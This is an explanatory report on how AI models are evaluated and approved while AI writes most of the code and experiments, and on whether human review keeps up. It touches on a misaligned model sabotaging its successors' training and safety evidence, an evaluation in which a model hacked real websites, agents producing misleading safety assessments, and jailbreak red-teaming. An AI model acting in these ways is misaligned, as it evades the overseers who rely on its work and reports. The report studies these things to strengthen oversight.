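# Testing and approving AI models when AI research moves faster than people can review it

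## How AI models are tested and approved, and which steps AI now does

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff give the model tasks and questions to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave, and senior managers use the results to decide whether to release it. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model produces useful text. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers whether the model would help someone build a weapon, so testers have to judge it by what it does.

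An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Red-teaming is less structured. People or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail, so that the company finds weaknesses before outsiders do. Several leading companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules for which risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. California, New York and the European Union have started to require such frameworks from the developers of the most advanced models.

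At first, people wrote the tests for AI models and read the results. AI now does a growing share of both. This is part of a wider shift called research automation, in which AI does the work of building and studying AI, including writing code, running experiments, analyzing results and, increasingly, choosing what to try next. Producing more research does not by itself increase review capacity, which is the amount of work that qualified people can check properly in a given time.

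### From training to release

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, testing begins while a model is still in training. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic lists repeated evaluations, testing by outside parties and a formal release decision. (A system card is the long document that a company publishes about a model, with its test results.)

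An AI company may use a new model internally before any customer sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it has its own checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review before internal deployment and automated monitoring of how staff and AI agents use the models. Some models are never released to customers, so a process that checks models only before release would miss them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the August report covers one such model, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the Mythos 5 model on sale at the time and which Anthropic intended only for its own use.

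Before a model is released to the public, testers first assess what harm people could do with it. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. Other evaluations test the model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives users or goes along with misuse. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, and Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders who find them.

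The approval process can end in a decision against general release. Anthropic made that decision for Mythos Preview because of the model's large jump in capability, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets out how it approves its models. Company experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk the models pose and whether their benefits justify it. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints members of the board, learn of the decision afterwards.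 They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released in between. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, but only those internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in an earlier report. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds.

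### Anthropic's policy and its research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has changed a good deal since its first version in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as a set of if-then promises: once a model reached a given capability level, Anthropic would have matching safeguards in place, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not.

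Version 3.0 replaced that scheme in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that one reason for the change was that test results were no longer clear. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to help settle the question. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish, which makes review difficult even when AI does none of the research.

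The other reason was competition. Anthropic no longer promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep the absolute risk from its models below a fixed level. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The rest of the policy covers the risk reports, governance and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals on which the company grades itself.

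The plans and recommendations are organised around four capability thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and a second covers novel ones. A third covers misaligned AI (roughly, AI that acts against its developers' intentions) in places where sabotage could do lasting damage. Anthropic considers AI companies the most likely such places in the near term, because a model working there could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

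The fourth threshold is for automated research, and a company can reach it in either of two ways. Its models could be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with automation. The second route has several conditions:

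- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
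- If the trend continues, still greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Because yearly gains multiply, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain in a single year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling the productivity of researchers is different, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026. Twice the research input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

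In July Anthropic narrowed the definition again. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of a process that feeds on itself, and that a level pace is not evidence of one. A company in that position could remain below the threshold while producing an enormous amount of AI-written work for people to review.

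All of this is hard to measure. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wrote that month that ruling out that a model had crossed the research threshold then in force required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Results also arrive late, because the research behind a faster trend is finished before the trend shows up in benchmark scores. The threshold includes the words "or expects" for this reason, and Anthropic relied on expectations for future models when it declared the threshold met in a securities filing of 10 November, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Five days earlier, METR's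 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

Development can continue after a model crosses the threshold, but outside review becomes compulsory for any risk report that covers such models and is redacted so heavily that the public cannot judge its conclusions. At that point, Anthropic writes, AI systems might be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment, so developers should consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Anthropic recommends this as a standard for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone.

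### Which steps AI now does

Writing code is the most visible step that AI now does. By Anthropic's count in mid-2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That codebase matters to safety as well as to products because test programs and monitoring tools are also software.

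AI also runs experiments. In one case, people set the goal and the AI did most of the remaining work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model, with only high-level human input, had trained another model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was a hundredth of its size.

The tests are partly automated. The same announcement reports that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, in what Anthropic calls an automated alignment assessment. Red-teaming is also partly automated. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared its findings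 with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October, three months early.

Automated tests produce far more material than people can read. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a large retrospective review, which it began after a separate failure at OpenAI.

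On the public record, AI has its smallest role in the last step, the written analysis. Under the policy, human experts draft the risk report. Claude's documented role is as a critic, and the August report includes its review of the misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a concern he shared: a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on the measurement. But Claude belongs to the model family being assessed, so how much weight its comments deserve depends on whether those models are misaligned, which is what the assessment examines.

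### Code changes, research results and finished models

"Review" covers three rather different jobs, and arguments about automation go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A code change is the smallest thing that gets reviewed. An engineer, or now more often an AI agent, proposes adding or changing lines in shared software. A reviewer reads the lines, and automatic tests check that nothing obvious breaks. If a mistake gets through, someone can usually reverse the change. Anthropic counts these reviews among the barriers that could stop a misbehaving model inside the company.

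A research result is a claim, for example that a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive. The claim can be false even if the code behind it runs without errors. The researchers may have compared the new method with a badly tuned old one, let test questions leak into the training data, or run the experiment twenty times and reported only the best run. To check the claim, a reviewer has to understand the experiment's design and sometimes repeat the work, which takes time and computing power. During the review, other people and AI agents may already be building on the result.

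The people who approve a finished model for release have to judge the evidence and decide how much risk is acceptable, because no text they could read would settle the question. Two well-informed reviewers can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about release. A wrong approval may also be hard to reverse, particularly if someone has already used the model to do harm.

Each of these jobs depends on the ones below it. The evidence about a model consists of research results, all produced by code, so a bug in the program that scores a test can put a wrong figure in the system card and lead to a wrong decision. Most of the work that needs review is in thousands of code changes and experiments that the people who approve models will never see, even though the final approvals seem manageable because a company makes only a limited number each year.

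### Illustration: the backlog

In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend 48 minutes on each code change, so together they can check 100 changes a day. They receive 80. AI then raises the engineers' output eightfold, to 640 changes a day, while the number of reviewers stays at ten.

If the team keeps checking as carefully as before, its backlog grows by 540 changes a day. After a month of 20 working days, the backlog is 10,800 changes, which would take another 108 working days to clear even if no new work arrived. To avoid a backlog, the team can review 100 of every 640 changes, or about 16%, and approve the rest without review. This is less risky if the team can tell in advance which changes are dangerous. Or it can review every change for seven and a half minutes, less than a sixth of the time each one used to get.

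Keeping up with an eightfold rise in output by hiring would take 64 qualified reviewers instead of ten. But any lasting rise of more than a quarter, from 80 changes to over 100, is enough to create a queue that keeps growing.

### Illustration: Amdahl's law

The backlog is about how much work gets through. Speed is a separate matter, and for that there is an old result from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so that the remaining part limits the whole. If review takes a share *r* of a development cycle and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the cycle as a whole speeds up by

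1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*).

Take an invented cycle of ten days, two of them for review, so that *r* is 20%.

| | Review (days) | Everything else (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Everything else 10 times faster | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Everything else 100 times faster | 2 | 0.08 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Everything else instant | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
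| Everything else 10 times faster, review halved | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

If review takes two days, automating the other steps can't speed up the cycle more than fivefold. The last row shows why the company would be tempted to shorten review. Before automation, cutting a day of review would have made the cycle about 11% faster, which would hardly justify a dispute with the safety team. After everything else becomes ten times faster, cutting that day makes the cycle 56% faster, a larger gain than another tenfold speed-up of everything else would bring. The pressure to shorten review can grow even if everyone values safety as much as before, because review has gone from a fifth of the cycle to more than two thirds.

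Real cycles are more complicated, mostly in ways that weaken this result. AI labour does not shorten every other step. For example, the length of a training run depends on the speed of the chips. If four of the eight other days are a training run of fixed length, the cycle falls only to 6.4 days and review makes up 31% of it. A company can also start the next round of work while reviewers are still checking the last one. That gets around Amdahl's limit, but the new work then depends on unchecked results, and the company has to discard more of it if reviewers find an error late.

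Review can also become less effective without anyone cutting it outright. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. The 30-day gap between a risk report's coverage date and its publication, introduced in July 2026, is similarly meant to give reviewers time to do the job well. Both changes also allow more development to happen between reviews, and that amount grows as research speeds up.

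Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its own promises to delay therefore depend on where its competitors stand. If it is clearly ahead with a model past the research threshold, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If its competitors can all make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its safety measures match theirs. If the race is close and some rivals are less careful, the policy lets the company decide whether to delay.

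## Has AI research outrun human review?

The eightfold rise in output in the backlog example was hypothetical, but Anthropic has reported a real one. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It said this had already begun, and called human code review "a new bottleneck".

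That is one company's account of itself, and the other evidence is measured in several different units. Most figures count lines of code or hours of running time, a few are benchmark scores, and very few measure review.

### What the companies count

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that Anthropic would not have done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes therefore did not save Anthropic four years of labour, but somebody still had to be willing to accept more than 800 changes to the codebase.

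The figure of more than 80% for Claude's share of merged code is probably an underestimate. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

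In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to the smaller survey behind Anthropic's February risk report partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and that objection applies here too.

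By August, Anthropic was publishing a different measure, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work and is at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

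OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was still below the human one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, spread over many agents working at once, including agents that other agents started. An agent that runs all day and gets nowhere adds as much to this total as one that succeeds. The figure therefore shows how much activity there is to supervise, but is a weak guide to how much research gets done.

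At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth.

The same report gives agents' success rates on tasks grouped by how long a person would need to do them. The rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed more steering on harder tasks. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

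A middling success rate makes review difficult because someone has to find out which results are right. Reviewers can check just a sample when they know nearly all the results are right, and they will check everything when they know nearly all are wrong. AI already does some of this sorting at OpenAI and Anthropic, because it also produced their success rates. OpenAI used an AI classifier and counted only tasks for which it could establish an outcome. Anthropic used Claude as the judge when it reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

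### How much faster the models improve

METR (2026) distinguishes AI's contribution to research inputs from acceleration in research output, meaning the capabilities of new models. Code, agent hours and staff estimates are evidence about inputs, and companies tend to report their successes. Output is closer to what people care about, but it lags behind the research.

The most thorough attempt to measure output is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

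METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR thinks a doubling is likely on well-specified tasks but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

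It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Also, if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

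Readers can debate the benchmark trend, but they must take the expert judgement on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Two other pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, though both depend on Anthropic's data. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to the models that Anthropic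 has not released. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at the old rate, an interpretation that the public models alone still allow.

### Why a doubling may mean ten times the work

A twofold speed-up is compatible with eight times as much code, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

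In the earlier example, doubling the pace required an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power only triples, as in a normal year, methods have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

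Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With no additional computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising. Cotra's estimate is perhaps ten times the research labour Anthropic would have without AI. Cotra calls this "very uncertain", though Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times.

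The tenfold increase in research labour matters more for review than the twofold increase in the pace of research, because reviewers check code, experiments and analyses rather than benchmark scores. If each unit of labour produces about as much to check as before, review capacity would have to grow about tenfold to keep up, even though research advances only twice as fast.

### What happened to review in public projects

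Neither company has published a measure of how closely people read what the agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence on GitHub, the website that hosts most of the world's open-source software. A proposed change there is called a pull request, and reviewers can comment on particular lines before anyone merges it. The study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026.

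Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700, an increase of 183%. For contributors with detectable AI use, the increase was 202%. The others also more than doubled their output, but some of them were probably using AI too, since several common tools leave no trace. The researchers found traces of AI in 17% of the pull requests from the second quarter of 2026 and treat that as a minimum.

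Bodkin and colleagues separate out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, most likely with automation. They group the remaining changes by whether they show signs of AI.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Merged changes that a person reviewed** | | |
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
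| **Human comments per thousand lines reviewed** | | |
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The share of ordinary code changes that got a review stayed almost the same. AI-assisted changes had a lower review rate, but the difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of merged changes, so a few very busy projects probably account for it. However, reviewers now comment much less on the same amount of code. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

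Part of the reason is that changes have become longer. Based on the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed change had about 370 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024, and about 640 lines and 1.1 comments in June 2026. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, while the average change grew by about three quarters. This resembles the last option in the backlog example, in which the team looks at every change but gives each line less attention.

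Comments are only a proxy for attention, however. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would be expected to comment on. The comment counts leave out remarks by AI reviewers, which may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. Cleaner code also needs fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a falling rate does not prove poor understanding, and propose using it only to decide where auditors should look more closely.

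The high-volume accounts are the most worrying case. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that anyone reviewed fell by more than half. Some of the fall comes from projects that joined the data later. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026.

Human review may keep up better or worse at AI companies than in public projects. The companies can pay reviewers and require review before code is merged, which open-source projects often cannot. Anthropic also has Claude read every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. But the companies rely on AI far more heavily. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, while 17% of public changes show a visible trace of AI. The few direct reports from inside the companies are not reassuring. Bodkin and colleagues quote the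 OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is only one person's habit, though, and the quote doesn't show whether a colleague or a program checked the code instead.

### The case for doubt

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still think the alarm premature, partly because writing more code is not the same as making more progress. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implied. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. Engineers who write eight times as much must therefore be putting more code into each project or trying ideas that used to take too much work to try. Kwa concluded that, under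 standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. If most of the additional code has little value, the gain could be smaller.

AI's most dramatic results also come from tasks where success is easy to define. When Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training. In another project, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents'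 result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

AI is less reliable at choosing what to do. For 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step. A judge model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what agents write. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

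Computing power is another limit. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the agents don't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because the work AI cannot automate takes up a growing share of people's time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, but Anthropic redacted the details.

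Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. Review could similarly limit research. Work awaiting review would pile up, and research would slow to the reviewers' pace.

Sceptics are probably right that counts of code and agent hours exaggerate progress. Review could still be falling behind, because useless code also takes time to review, and bad code can do harm if a reviewer approves it without checking it properly. Whether review slows research depends on whether managers refuse to use unchecked work when the queue gets long. The public projects, at least, kept accepting changes while reviewers left fewer comments.

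### Which parts of the premise hold

The increase in output is well established. Anthropic and OpenAI both report it, using different measures, and it also appears in GitHub data that neither company controls. The size of the increase is much less certain. Code per regular contributor has nearly tripled in public projects, and code per engineer at Anthropic has increased eightfold, but both figures measure volume, and nobody knows how much of the code is useful.

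AI has probably about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but this has not been established. The published benchmark analysis is also consistent with a much smaller effect, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR is secret. The estimate does not carry over to the rest of the industry, because METR examined only one company.

The evidence that AI research has outrun human review is strongest for code. Anthropic says its human reviewers have become a bottleneck, and people working on public AI projects comment far less per line of code than they did in early 2024. There is no comparable measurement for research results or for the evidence behind release decisions. Both take longer to check than a code change, so the strain probably extends beyond code, but this is an inference.

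None of these figures shows that more mistakes now get through at AI companies, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2014 research on three open-source projects, which found that participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release, but people wrote the code then. To find out whether the same holds now, a company could trace its serious defects back and record how much human and automated review the code behind each one had received, as Chan and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026.

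## The case for making human understanding a condition of approval

When AI produces work faster than people can read it, a company can keep its approval process running by letting people sign off on changes they don't understand. Some researchers think this should not count as approval. An approver who can't tell a good change from a bad one has no basis for refusing either, so their signature gives no information about the work. On this view, a company should not use a change until somebody there can explain it.

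Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield connect this view to a statement from March 2024. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing that month for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Hadfield attended, as did Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bans AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers creating new systems at least as capable as themselves, so it applies to an AI that trains its successor.

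The red line does not mention understanding, and the scientists also favoured automating the evaluation of models, with human oversight. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, so a company can respect the red line only if its people understand what they approve. The word "assistance" supports this somewhat, because it is hard to assist with work one can't follow. A company could reply, though, that it assisted by setting the goal and supplying the computing power.

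The argument is particularly strong for safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment without intending to sabotage it. Much of this research consists of tasks that people find hard to supervise, and an approver who cannot follow the research can judge only how persuasive it looks.

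*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that programmers without AI help have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it. With AI they can skip that step, so a company that wants its staff to understand the code now has to require it. For scientific publishing, Pennock (2026) similarly concludes in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists who use these agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the research.

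### How much understanding is enough

The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output and override it (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). But the Act is vague about how much they must understand.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. To meet it, a person in a given job must be able to check whether an output is right and not just plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one does not make up for being unable to do another. The person need not be able to do the whole job by hand. A software engineer, for example, may forget a programming language's syntax but must know what the program assumes and how it could fail.

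Someone whose understanding is below the threshold can still give approval, but has become "an assignable point of blame". Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually. Normally the AI makes up for what the person does not know, and the tests pass. The lack of understanding shows only when something unusual happens and somebody has to work out which assumption was wrong. More reliable AI doesn't solve this, because people then get less practice at dealing with failures.

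This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues do not measure where the threshold lies. They leave the question of which abilities decline under which kinds of automation to future research. If the decline is gradual, there is no natural minimum, and a company would have to choose one.

Lin and colleagues want employers to test their staff's understanding without AI help. Software engineers, for example, could diagnose bugs inserted on purpose. If staff fall short, the employer can change how they work with AI, add a second reviewer or give the responsibility to people who can handle it. Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose that a failed test should stop a release.

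### How a comprehension audit would work

In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it, much as in a thesis defence.

Suppose a team of four wants a model to be more honest about unfinished work. AI agents write 200,000 practice conversations in which an assistant admits that it has not completed a task. The agents add these to the training recipe (the data and settings for training a model) and compare the old and new recipes in 40 small training runs. According to their summary, the model's false reports of success fell from 12% of test tasks to 5%. The team lead reads the summary and approves the new recipe for the company's next model.

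The auditors work inside the company for months and follow its code changes, experiments and upcoming approvals. They audit whole contributions, meaning pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs. In the example, the contribution consists of the conversations, the code, the 40 runs and the conclusion, even if the agents spread the work over hundreds of code changes. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

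Auditors don't have time to audit every contribution. They choose some because they are important or new, some at random, and some because of warning signs, such as the drop in review comments found on GitHub. Suppose they pick the new recipe at random. They read the code, the experiment records and the documents about past decisions without telling the team. If they had chosen the recipe for its importance, they could then decide that it didn't need a meeting and write a short report explaining why. But they have to hold the meeting for every random pick, because skipping some would make the sample no longer random.

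The team finds out only then. The meeting has to take place before the team's members have time to learn what they should already have known, though Bodkin and colleagues do not specify a number of days. The department decides who attends, and the auditors can call in anyone else who did a substantial part of the work. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

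The meeting might last 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. Its members must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after the work was finished. They do not all need to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one of them has to. How much they need to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects | In the example |
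| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | How the code selects conversations and handles unusual cases |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Where the 12% and 5% come from, and whether any runs failed |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | Why such conversations make a model more honest, as far as anyone in the field knows |

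In the example, the lead explains the design well. An auditor asks how the team kept the test tasks out of the training data, and the lead answers that the agents removed duplicates. When the auditor asks how the code recognises a duplicate, the lead says it looks for similar texts. But a colleague opens the file and finds that the code removes only exact copies. A test task with one word changed would have stayed in the training data, and nobody in the room knows how many such near-copies there are. The model may therefore have improved partly because it had already seen the answers.

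The auditors can pass a team, pass it conditionally or fail it. They give a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap, when the gap is in a less important area or when the team lost the knowledge because somebody left. One critical gap in a central part of the work is enough to fail a team. The team in the example fails because its main result depends on a clean test.

After a failure, the company must hold every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. If it has already trained its next model with the new recipe, it cannot use that model yet. A senior executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem. The team has to look for near-copies, repeat the comparison if necessary, and show the auditors that it now understands the code. The hold ends once the auditors confirm this.

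The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board, which could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The hold stays in place during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. If a department fails repeatedly, or a failure affects a critical system, the company suspends the department's authority to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards. The company's own research leaders enforce these penalties and the auditors only monitor compliance, so enforcement depends largely on whether those leaders will delay their own products.

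### How many audits a company needs

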